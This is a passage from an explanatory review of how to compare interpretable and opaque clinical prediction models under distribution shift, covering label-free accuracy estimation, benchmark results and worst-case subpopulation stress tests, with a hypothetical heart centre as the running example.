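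Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), describes a model that was meant to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. If a second hospital's X-rays also came mostly from patients who had already been treated, the shortcut would still work there, and the better model at the first hospital would probably do better again. The shortcut would fail on patients who had not yet been diagnosed, for whom a detector is most useful.

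The audit does not prove that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to performance under most real shifts. A benchmark built from two real hospitals can be a fair sample of how hospitals differ even if it never tests a shortcut. If most natural shifts leave shortcuts useful, the model with the higher source accuracy will usually do better on the target too. Looking only at benchmarks where source and target accuracy are weakly correlated would then overstate the danger of relying on source accuracy. A weak correlation also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark tests shortcuts, since label noise or a change in image noise can cause it too. The heart centre needs to know whether its own practices change the meaning of anything the models use. Its staff may know, for example, that ward codes differ between the hospitals, which they couldn't learn from an average over benchmarks.

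### Reversals inside an upward line

A clear line for a whole target can also hide large groups of cases on which the better source models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the source data and measure their ID accuracy.
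2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on every target case.
3. Fix the number of cases to select, and give each case an adjustable weight between 0 and 1.
4. Change the weights step by step to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected cases as low as possible, with a penalty for selecting too many or too few.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

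The team looked for the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3:

| Target data | Cases | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photos | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
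| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the X-ray subset contains more than half of the target. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all the X-rays and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected ones.

Both figures can be correct because the model that does better on source data may be much more accurate on the remaining cases. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on source data. On the target, A is 2 points less accurate than B on 77% of cases and 15 points more accurate on the other 23%. Overall, A is more accurate by 0.23 × 15 − 0.77 × 2, or about 1.9 points, so a hospital that cares only about total accuracy on that target should still choose A.

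One objection is that a search for subsets that reverse the ranking is bound to find some. With only two models, this is true whenever each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Suppose the trees are right on 80% of 1,000 patients and the scorecard on 79%, and that the trees are right on 55 of the 100 patients on whom they disagree. Dropping those 55 leaves 945 patients on whom the scorecard leads by 4.8 points, but only because of how the analyst picked them.

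Salaudeen and colleagues tested the selected cases on new models to guard against the possibility that the search had exploited accidental errors of individual models. If it had, the reversal should disappear in models the search had never used. They still found the reversal, including when the two sets of models came from different design families, although the correlation changed in strength. Rank correlations gave similar results, so a few extreme models were not responsible. Separately chosen subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than chance would predict.

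Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals either. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen cases and was near zero on the cases that models most often got wrong. The X-ray subset also had a similar mix of outcomes to the full target, with 39% of its images recorded as having no finding, compared with 38% of the full target.

Wrong target labels may still explain part of the reversal. If a hospital has recorded a diseased lung as healthy, a model that reads the X-ray correctly is marked wrong, so better models will tend to score worse on that image, and new models would repeat the pattern. The check on the most misclassified cases covers images that nearly every model gets "wrong", but it may miss images that only the better models get "wrong". One result counts against label errors as the whole explanation. Among general-purpose vision-language models not trained on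 the source task, accuracy on the source data and on the selected cases rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 for X-rays. If wrong labels had caused the reversal, the better vision-language models should have done worse on those cases too. The authors warn against taking this as proof that such models are robust, since the public images may have been in their training data.

These checks support the claim that the reversals reflect something the source-trained models share. They don't show that the same reversal would occur in a new group of patients, because the team chose and tested the subsets on the same images. That would matter to the heart centre if its mix of patients differed from the test's. In the example with models A and B, B becomes more accurate than A once the cases that favour A make up less than about 12% of the total.

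To use this, the centre would have to recognise the relevant patients from their charts, whereas OODSelect picks them using their outcomes. The X-ray subset has only a partial description. One category of chest-lining conditions was present in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the target images, but that difference is too small for a doctor to use in deciding which model to trust for a particular patient.

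## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled target data

Ranking the two models by their Boston accuracy does not use the heart centre's 1,000 charts. Label-free methods estimate a model's accuracy from how it behaves on such charts, before anyone knows the outcomes. The two versions of the heart centre showed that no method can do this for every kind of shift, so each method relies on something staying the same between source and target.

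### Using the model's confidence

A model that gives a patient a 30% risk of death predicts survival with 70% confidence. If its risks were perfectly calibrated at the heart centre, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, and calibrating them on source data seldom makes them calibrated elsewhere. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the change in confidence instead, which they call the difference of confidences:

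estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

Suppose the trees are 92% accurate in Boston with an average confidence of 95%, and their average confidence at the heart centre is 88%. Confidence is 7 points lower at the centre, so the estimated accuracy there is 92 − 7 = 85%. This estimate is correct if the trees are overconfident by 3 points in both places. If their true accuracy at the centre is 80%, their overconfidence has grown to 8 points and the estimate is 5 points too high.

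Guillory and colleagues tested the idea on image networks. They also tried a version that learns from other, labelled shifts how much accuracy is usually lost for each point of lost confidence. This version cut the error in predicted accuracy by 46% on difficult natural shifts. Standard statistical distances between two datasets predicted accuracy on natural shifts less well than plain average confidence did.

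Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaces the average with a cutoff:

1. Record the model's confidence on each source test case.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the model's source error rate.
3. Take the share of target cases below the same threshold as the estimated target error.

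If a model is 90% accurate in Boston, the threshold is the 10th percentile of its confidence there. If its confidence is below that threshold for 18% of the heart centre's patients, its estimated accuracy at the centre is 82%.

The cases below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. In general,

true error = share below the threshold + confident errors − unconfident successes

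Suppose 100 of 1,000 Boston patients are below the threshold and the model is wrong on 40 of them. It must then be wrong on 60 of the other 900, because step 2 makes the number of patients below the threshold equal the total number of errors. The 60 errors above the threshold therefore offset the 60 correct predictions below it. ATC's estimate is correct at the heart centre only if these two counts are equal there too. Suppose 180 of the 1,000 patients there are below the threshold, and the model is wrong on 70 of them and right on 110. The estimate of 82% is correct if the model is wrong on 110 of the other 820 patients. If it is wrong on 190 of them, its accuracy is 74%.

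On many image and text datasets, the two nearly cancelled. With its usual settings, ATC's average error was 0.8 points on remakes of the ImageNet photo collection and 2.7 points on satellite images. The error was much larger when the target contained subtypes of objects absent from training, ranging from about 7 to 18 points. A hospital that admits a kind of patient rarely seen in Boston is in a similar position.

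The same paper analyses a linear classifier that uses one reliable feature, with values spread evenly over a fixed range, and one spurious feature. In this simple case, ATC's accuracy estimate is exact however much the spurious correlation weakens in the target. When the two features point in opposite directions, they partly offset each other, which generally lowers the classifier's confidence. But if the reliable feature's range narrows in the target, ATC overestimates accuracy.

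Later methods drop the single threshold. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) describes a bird classifier that becomes almost always right at a lower confidence for one class than for the other. Its method learns how often a model is right in different regions of the model's raw output scores. The method beat ATC on that bird dataset and on product reviews but did worse on corrupted photos in 100 categories. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. This lets it estimate sensitivity and AUROC as well as accuracy. The paper reports 43% less estimation error on real-world classification tasks. Both methods still fit their adjustments to source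 data and assume that these carry over to the target data.

### Using agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses a pattern in how often pairs of neural networks make the same prediction. Where accuracy on the line holds, a pair's agreement on the source also predicts its agreement on the target along a straight line, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and height. Since measuring agreement takes no labels, an analyst can find the accuracy line without any target outcomes:

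1. Train several networks on the source data, or save one network at several points during training.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on source cases and on target cases.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a line.
4. If the points don't lie close to the line, stop.
5. Put each model's source accuracy into the line to get its estimated target accuracy.

Suppose one pair agrees on 94% of Boston's patients and 86% of the heart centre's, and another pair agrees on 88% and 76% respectively. The line through these two points nearly matches the accuracy line in the earlier example, so it gives the same predictions for the trees and the scorecard.

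The fourth step gives this method a warning that the confidence methods lack. On satellite images, the fit was nearly perfect for both accuracy and agreement. On tumour images from a new hospital, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so an analyst without labels could have seen the problem from the poor agreement fit. A more elaborate version, which also uses each model's agreement with the others on the target, had an average error of 1.3 points on the satellite images and 5.5 on the tumour images.

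Because the line slopes upward, the basic version always gives the higher accuracy estimate to the model that did better in Boston. It helps in choosing between two models only by checking whether the Boston ranking can be trusted. The more elaborate version can reverse that ranking, but it also relies on the two lines matching.

### Bounding the worst case

The methods so far produce a single estimate of accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that such estimates are usually too high when accuracy has fallen a lot, and that the overestimate grows with the fall. A comparison based on them would therefore favour the model whose accuracy fell further by overestimating its accuracy more.

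Their alternative is an upper limit on the error. If the true outcomes followed some rule, a model's target error would equal its source error plus the extra disagreement with that rule on the target. Nobody knows the rule for the target, so the team trains a second model, the critic, to play its part as unfavourably as possible. The critic learns to agree with the original model on source cases and disagree with it on target cases. Its disagreement rate on the target minus its rate on the source is the disagreement discrepancy, and

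target error ≤ source error + disagreement discrepancy + allowance for limited data

Suppose the trees are wrong on 8% of Boston's patients, and the critic disagrees with them on 4% of patients in Boston and 19% at the heart centre. The first two terms, the 8% error and the 15-point rise in disagreement, add up to 23%. With 1,000 charts from each place, the allowance for 95% confidence is almost 9 points, so the trees' accuracy at the centre is at least about 68%. With 10,000 charts from each, the allowance would be under 3 points.

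The bound assumes that, from source to target data, the model's disagreement with the true labels grows no more than its disagreement with the worst critic the team can find. The critics are linear classifiers that use features a neural network has already learned. This bound is much tighter than the older one because it fixes one model in the pair instead of considering every pair in a class. In tests on image datasets, it held almost every time and stayed informative even where accuracy had fallen by 70 points.

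Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten the bound further. Some of the heart centre's patients have charts much like those of Boston patients. The critic's two training objectives conflict on these charts, and it disagrees with the model more than necessary. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to tell the two hospitals' charts apart, and use its output to weight each target case in the disagreement objective. A chart equally typical of both hospitals gets a weight of about 0.5, and a chart seen almost only at the centre gets a weight near 1. The resulting bounds were closer to the true error and still reliable.

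The refinement adds the assumption that, where the two sets of charts overlap, the model errs no more often on the target than on the source. Like the original bound, it also assumes that a single rule is correct in both places, which Mishra and Liu say holds in most practical cases. That is doubtful for tabular data, because concept shift explained most of the large losses in WhyShift. If the heart centre treats deterioration earlier than Boston does, the trees may make errors on patients with familiar charts, and the refined method discounts disagreement on those patients.

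### How well the scores rank neural networks

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most earlier tests covered fewer natural shifts, and some compared only models of the same design. For each dataset, the study measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method ranked the models correctly, 0 means no relation, and −1 means it reversed the order.

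| Target data | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement on the line | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificially corrupted photos | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| NICO++, photos with new backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.932 | 0.844 |
| FMoW, satellite images from other times and regions | 0.964 | 0.172 | 0.859 | 0.681 |
| Camelyon17, tumour images from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 0.796 |
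| CheXpert, chest X-rays of ill women | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | −0.786 |

Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the mix of classes a model predicts on the target data with the mix of true classes in the source data.

The methods ranked models well on corrupted photos, the data researchers had most often used to test them, but badly on both medical datasets. COT was the best method on the tumour images but ranked the X-ray models in nearly reverse order. A hospital without labels could not tell which method's ranking to trust.

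Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on CheXpert and two similar datasets to confident errors caused by spurious correlations. In one of those datasets, most blond people in the training photos are women, and networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. ATC counts these errors as correct predictions. Agreement on the line can also fail when networks share a shortcut, because they then agree on wrong answers.

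Each of these three targets is also unusual in being a single subgroup in which every case has the same correct answer. That alone could explain COT's result, because a model that correctly calls every patient ill predicts a mix of classes very different from the source's. It probably doesn't explain the failures of ATC and agreement. The team also tested those two and three other methods on separate categories of a dataset of drawings and photos. Every target case again had the same correct answer, but there was no strong spurious correlation, and the five methods' average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category. Confident errors are only a plausible explanation for the failures on the tumour images, which are not one of the three subgroup datasets.

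The benchmark's averages across methods need care because a single method can shift them. Meta-distribution energy has a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets. On CIFAR-10-C its correlation is −0.832, and leaving it out raises the average from 0.75 to 0.92. Part of the problem may be the direction of its scale, since a score that ranks models almost backwards is still informative when reversed. But on CheXpert its correlation is +0.535, and leaving it out lowers the average from −0.25 to −0.34.

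Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, report similar results for ATC, with an average correlation of 0.942 across six ImageNet shifts but only 0.111 on the tumour images. They prefer the nuclear norm, a score that is high when a model's predictions are confident and spread over many classes. Its correlation on the tumour images was 0.772. In a separate test with one network, though, it became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. With a death rate of 16%, that ratio is about 0.19.

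### Why families are harder to compare

Apart from questions of scale, a label-free method can be wrong about every model in a pool and still rank them correctly. If ATC overestimates the accuracy of every network by 10 points, their order doesn't change. Across families, the errors may differ:

estimated difference = true difference + (error for the opaque model − error for the interpretable model)

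Suppose the trees are 80% accurate at the heart centre and the scorecard 79%. If ATC overestimates the trees by 2 points and the scorecard by 6, it estimates 82% for the trees and 85% for the scorecard, and so ranks them in the wrong order. High rank correlations among networks are evidence that ATC's errors are similar from one network to another, but not evidence of how those errors compare with its errors on scorecards or tree ensembles.

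A short decision tree shows one way in which the errors can differ. Each patient ends up in one of the tree's leaves, and everyone in a leaf gets the same risk. A tree with six leaves therefore has at most six confidence values. This made-up tree is 90% accurate in Boston:

| Leaf | Risk of death | Confidence | Share of Boston patients | Share of heart-centre patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 98% | 40% | 33% |
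| B | 4% | 96% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 13% | 12% |
| D | 25% | 75% | 10% | 12% |
| E | 40% | 60% | 8% | 15% |
| F | 70% | 70% | 4% | 8% |

ATC needs a threshold with 10% of Boston's patients below it, but none exists. A threshold just above leaf E's confidence has 8% below it, and one just above leaf F's has 12%. At the heart centre, these thresholds give estimated accuracies of 85% and 77%, an 8-point range. An analyst could count half of leaf F's patients as below the threshold, which gives the required 10% in Boston and an estimate of 81% at the heart centre. A network with thousands of distinct confidence values doesn't need this extra assumption. A scorecard has many possible totals, so it has less of this problem than a six-leaf tree.

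The difference of confidences works for this tree, giving an estimate of 86%. This is right if each leaf's death rate is the same at the heart centre as in Boston, or if the effects of any differences on accuracy cancel out. Doctors can consider whether each leaf's death rate is likely to be the same, which they can't do for a thousand-branch ensemble.

Model families also differ in calibration. For a yes-or-no outcome, making all of a model's confidences more extreme by the same rescaling leaves the same patients below ATC's threshold, so this kind of overconfidence doesn't affect its accuracy estimate. The estimate suffers when confidence stops tracking correctness on unfamiliar patients, which depends on the model's form. As a patient's urine output moves beyond anything seen in Boston, a logistic regression's predicted risk continues towards 0 or 1, so the model becomes more confident,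 whereas a tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last cutoff. Yu and colleagues found that even among neural networks, the methods' success on one dataset varied with the network's design and pretraining.

The evidence against agreement on the line is more direct. *Agreement-on-the-Line* also tested conventional methods, including linear models, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, on photos with artificial fog. They all followed the same accuracy line as the neural networks, but among pairs of models from the same family, only the networks had an agreement line that matched it. Fitting the line to pairs of scorecards or pairs of forests could therefore give a wrong accuracy estimate. An analyst could instead fit it to networks and apply it to both of the heart centre's models, but this works only if scorecards, trees and networks share an accuracy line on hospital data.

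The disagreement bounds are also hard to compare across the two models, because a scorecard has no learned features for a linear critic to reuse and so needs another kind of critic. A more flexible critic can disagree with a model in more ways, which raises the bound even if the model's accuracy is the same. Using the same kind of critic for both models would be fairer, but it would still give only two upper limits on error, which can't rank the models any more than the older bounds could.

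### Tests with more than one kind of model

No published study seems to have used these scores to rank a mix of interpretable and opaque models and then checked the ranking against target labels. For ImageNet, Deng and colleagues used both conventional classifiers and vision-language models, which match images to text descriptions, but all of these models are neural networks.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) comes nearest. It introduces a method called SEES and tests it on three tabular datasets with boosted trees, a small neural network and a single decision tree. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, when one version of SEES estimated how much each model's accuracy had changed:

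| Dataset | Boosted trees | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Income | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The size of the error depends on the model family. The difference between families is larger for BBSE, an older method that assumes label shift. On the insurance data, its typical error was 2.1 points for boosted trees and 10.8 for the neural network.

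The method's errors were fairly similar for boosted trees and the single decision tree, which is mildly encouraging for the heart centre. But the table gives only the average size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the method picked the better model. If the errors for the two models were unrelated, the estimated difference in accuracy would typically be off by 2.6 points on the insurance data and 4.9 on the employment data. It would be closer if the errors tended to go in the same direction. The decision tree could also be up to 50 levels deep, so a person might not be able to read it.

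Researchers could run the missing test on TableShift, which has labels for its target data. They would train scorecards and boosted trees on each task, hide the target labels, and count how often each estimation method identifies the model that is more accurate on the target data. The baseline would be choosing the model with the higher source accuracy.

### Bringing in an outside model

Because these methods rely on models trained on the source data, a natural idea is to consult a model trained on something else. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, do this for image classifiers with CLIP or SigLIP, two vision-language models trained on very large collections of images and text. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

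1. Run both the classifier and the outside model on the unlabelled target images.
2. Rescale the outside model's confidence to resemble the classifier's.
3. Average the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about each image.
4. Score each image by how well the classifier's prediction matches this average.
5. Set a threshold on source data, as in ATC, and count the target images below it as errors.

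With CLIP, FRAP's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points across 18 target datasets, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for ATC. FRAP was the best method on six of the 18. On one natural shift of ordinary photos, it was off by 2 points and ATC by about 12, but on handwritten digits it was off by 12 points and the difference-of-confidences method by only 2.

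The outside knowledge may contribute less than these averages suggest. When the team replaced the outside model with random predictions, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. When they used CLIP's own answers as the true labels, the average error was 10.3 points.

For choosing between families, an outside model has one real attraction, which is that it can judge both candidates by the same standard. On a yes-or-no prediction it sides with exactly one of them whenever they disagree. If it is right on a share r of the disagreements, regardless of which candidate is right, then

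measured difference = true difference × (2r − 1)

An outside model that is right 70% of the time would shrink a 2-point lead to 0.8 points but would still rank the better candidate first.

The outside model can be right on most disagreements and still rank the candidates wrongly if it is more accurate when one candidate is right than when the other is. Suppose the scorecard and the trees disagree on 100 of 1,000 patients, and the scorecard is right on 60 of them, so it leads by 2 points. The outside model is another complex learner and tends to make the same mistakes as the trees. It agrees with the trees on 32 of the 40 patients where they are right and on 24 of the 60 where they are wrong, so it is right on 68% of the disagreements. But it agrees with the trees 56 times and with the scorecard only 44 times, so the trees appear to lead by 1.2 points.

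FRAP doesn't provide even this common standard, because it mixes each classifier's own predictions into the reference used to evaluate it. The published tests also cover only neural image classifiers, and CLIP can't process a table of blood results. The nearest equivalent for the heart centre would be a tabular foundation model working from the Boston records. Its predictions would reflect the relation between charts and deaths in Boston, so if that relation differs at the centre, the foundation model will be wrong about many of the same patients as the two models it is meant to evaluate.

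## Stress-testing when no target data exist

Every label-free method needs patient charts from the target. Sometimes a developer has to choose between the models before any charts are available, because the heart centre has not opened or the buyers are still unknown. The developer can then run a stress test, which uses labelled Boston patients to calculate how badly each model would do if the mix of patients changed for the worse.

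### The worst subpopulation of a given size

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) measures a model's highest average loss over any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is the error rate. The developer chooses α and the variables that can define a subpopulation, such as age or diagnosis.

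Suppose one variable divides Boston's patients into routine and complex cases:

| | Routine (80% of patients) | Complex (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model's errors | 2% | 30% | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6% |
| Interpretable model's errors | 9% | 14% | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10% |

Both models do worse on complex patients. The worst subpopulation of size α therefore includes all the complex patients, plus enough routine ones to make up the remaining α − 0.2. For any α of at least 0.2,

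opaque model's worst case = [0.2 × 30 + (α − 0.2) × 2] / α = 2 + 5.6/α

interpretable model's worst case = [0.2 × 14 + (α − 0.2) × 9] / α = 9 + 1/α

The two are equal when 4.6/α = 7, so α is about 0.66. The opaque model is better on average, but its worst case is worse for any smaller α:

| α | Complex patients in the worst subpopulation | Opaque | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
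| 0.8 | 25% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| 0.66 | 30% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 30.0% | 14.0% |

Choosing α means assuming that no type of patient will be more than 1/α times as common in the target as in the source. At the crossing point that factor is about 1.5, enough to raise the share of complex patients from 20% to 30%. A specialist hospital could easily exceed that. If heart failure accounts for 10% of Boston's patients and 60% of the heart centre's, α must be about 0.17 or less to cover the change.

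Investors use the same calculation under the name conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes, such as a portfolio's worst 5% of days. Here the outcomes are the expected losses for different types of patient. If μ is the expected loss for a patient's type, and η is the level that separates the worst share α from the rest, then

worst-case loss = η + (average of max(μ − η, 0)) / α

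For the opaque model at α = 0.5, η is 2% and the average excess is 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 points. This gives 2 + 5.6/0.5 = 13.2%, as in the table.

With many variables, few patients have the same type, so μ can't be estimated directly from the data. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's losses from the chosen variables. They then average losses over the worst share α in a separate part of the data, correcting for the second model's errors.

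A developer who can't settle on α can set a maximum acceptable error instead and find the smallest α at which the model stays within it. With a limit of 15%, the interpretable model passes at every α and the opaque model only down to 0.43. But with a limit of 10.25%, the opaque model passes down to 0.68 and the interpretable model only down to 0.80. Which model looks more robust can therefore depend on the limit.

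### Worst cases for drug doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues tried their measure on a choice between interpretable and opaque models. They used records of 4,788 patients to compare how well linear regression, ridge regression, boosted trees and random forests predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Linear regression's worst-case loss stayed close to the others' for subpopulations as small as 5%, and the team concludes that a user would naturally choose a linear model for its simplicity. All four models did badly at that size, with losses up to six times the average. The result is fairly good evidence that the linear model does no worse on its weakest groups than the tree models do on theirs, although 5% of these patients is only about 240 people.

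The team's other experiment checked the measure against later data. Four neural networks were 59% to 61% accurate on satellite images from before 2014. A network trained by invariant risk minimisation had the lowest average loss, but one based on CLIP looked best on the worst-case curves. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%. This result is encouraging, but it is only one success, and earlier studies had already found CLIP models unusually robust, including on this dataset.

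### Limiting the test to a particular change

A worst case over all variables may combine changes that would never happen together. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) describes a method in which the user lists the variables whose distribution must stay fixed and those whose distribution may change. The method then finds the worst subsample of a given size in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the full data.

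They applied this to a random forest that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. They fixed demographics and disease status and let the ordering of a laboratory test vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. In the first hospital's data, the worst subsample with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of patients. The forest's estimated accuracy on that subsample was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This was a favourable test because the two hospitals belong to one network and the team knew which practice differed between them.

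Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the forest with qSOFA, a simple bedside score. The forest was significantly more accurate, even on the subsamples of each size where it performed worst. This is a demanding test because the method chose those patients to make the forest's performance as poor as possible. But only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a difference in accuracy could come almost entirely from false alarms. qSOFA may also compare better with the forest on other subsamples.

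### Worst cases on different patients

Comparing each model's own worst case can hide a reversal, as in this made-up example with two equally large groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model's errors | 18% | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| Interpretable model's errors | 6% | 20% | 13% | 20% |

Although the opaque model's worst case is 2 points better at every α, the interpretable model's error rate is 12 points lower at a hospital that treats only group A. The developer should instead look for the subpopulation where the opaque model does worst relative to the interpretable one. Here that difference is 14/α − 16 points for α of at least 0.5, so the ranking reverses once α falls below 0.875, when group A makes up more than 57% of patients. With the routine and complex patients, both approaches give a reversal at α = 0.66, because both models are weakest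 on the same group.

*Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) applies this idea when a hospital has its patients' charts but not their outcomes. The method compares two models by the average squared gap between predicted and actual survival. It lets the odds of survival for patients with the same predictions differ between hospitals, up to a limit the user sets. In simulations, bounding each model's score separately and subtracting gave ranges about 2.5 times as wide as bounding the difference directly. When the odds could differ by roughly 20%, the direct method identified the better model in 25% to 84% of simulated trials, depending on the setting, compared with 7% to 20% for subtraction.

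In two comparisons on breast cancer and one on a childhood kidney cancer, the direct method never favoured a model that later outcomes counted against. It was often inconclusive, as it should be when the evidence is weak. Its ranges were sometimes too narrow, especially when many patients had incomplete follow-up.

### The smallest shift that reverses the ranking

Instead of fixing the size of the shift, a developer can look for the smallest one that would overturn the ranking. In Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, the size of a shift is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The s-value of a result is

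s = exp(−KL divergence of the smallest shift that brings the result to zero)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. For two models, the result is the difference between their error rates.

If only the mix of routine and complex patients can change, the models tie when complex patients make up 7/23, or 30.4%, of the total. The KL divergence from Boston's mix is

0.304 × ln(0.304/0.2) + 0.696 × ln(0.696/0.8) ≈ 0.031

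so s is about 0.97. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they say that the threshold should depend on how much change one expects. In this example, s would be 0.6 if the tie came only when complex patients made up about 67% of the total.

An s-value for one variable at a time, which they call directional, is more useful here than a general one that allows any reweighting. The general version can give more weight to exactly those patients on whom the losing model was right. If a is the share of patients on whom only the opaque model is right, b the share on whom only the interpretable model is right, and d = a + b the disagreement rate, their formula reduces to

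s = 1 − d + 2√(ab)

This is always at least 1 − d, so any two models that disagree on fewer than 40% of patients would count as unstable under the 0.6 rule, even if one were never right when the other was wrong. Directional values also help the developer decide what to find out next. If the ranking is sensitive to age, the developer can ask for the average age expected at the new hospital and reweight the Boston patients to match.

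Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, search for the smallest change to the data that raises a model's error to a chosen level. The change can affect both the recorded values and the mix of cases. They compared logistic regression with a small neural network by how far individual features had to change to raise the error to 40%. On income data, where the two were almost equally accurate, logistic regression was less sensitive. On public-insurance data, the neural network was less sensitive, but it started at 71% accuracy, compared with 67% for logistic regression. Its error had to rise by 11 points to reach the threshold and logistic regression's by only 7, so this comparison partly measures ordinary accuracy.

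### Changes that reweighting misses

Most of these tests change only the mix of patients and assume no concept shift. In the main example, suppose the opaque model's error on routine patients rises from 2% to 6% because treatment has changed, while the interpretable model's errors stay the same. The opaque model's overall error becomes 10.8%, and it loses its lead even though the mix hasn't changed. Subbaswamy and colleagues' sepsis test goes a little further. It varies test orders while holding disease status fixed, which also changes what a test order implies about disease, but it can use only combinations that occur in the data. They note that one can't reliably judge from emergency-department records how a model would do in intensive care, where events occur that the records don't contain.

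Some newer methods alter cases instead of reweighting them. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) raise or lower a feature's average while moving the data as little as possible overall. To raise the average age, for example, they add the same number of years to every patient. The outcomes of these altered patients are unknown, so the test shows how predictions change but not whether they are right. A model that did not use age would appear stable under this test even if its predictions were wrong.

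*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared simulated changes of scanner and patient sex with real ones on a chest X-ray dataset. The simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in 83% of combinations of model and shift. This helps anticipate a drop, but it doesn't show whether two models that both get worse will keep the same ranking.

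It is even harder to stress-test a predictor against changes in variables that nobody recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives worst-case bounds for such changes, but the user has to assume how strong the variables' effects are. Some labelled target cases would help the user choose that strength, but none are available in this setting.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

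A test that allows too many kinds of change may be unable to separate the models. In the extreme case, where a subpopulation can be defined by both the full chart and the outcome, the worst one contains as many of a model's errors as will fit. The worst-case error rate is then the overall error rate divided by α, the subpopulation's share of the population, up to a maximum of 100%. At α = 0.1 this rate is 76% for the opaque model and 100% for the interpretable one, and below α = 0.076 it is 100% for both. The ranking never reverses because the test only repeats the comparison of overall error rates until both models reach the maximum.

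Small subpopulations also make the estimates imprecise. If Boston's test set has 1,000 patients, 200 of them are complex. If the models disagree on 30% of those, the 16-point gap between their error rates has a margin of error of about 7 points. With only 50 complex patients, the margin would be about 15 points. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) had this problem with real patient groups, where small samples and rare outcomes may have hidden differences between models.

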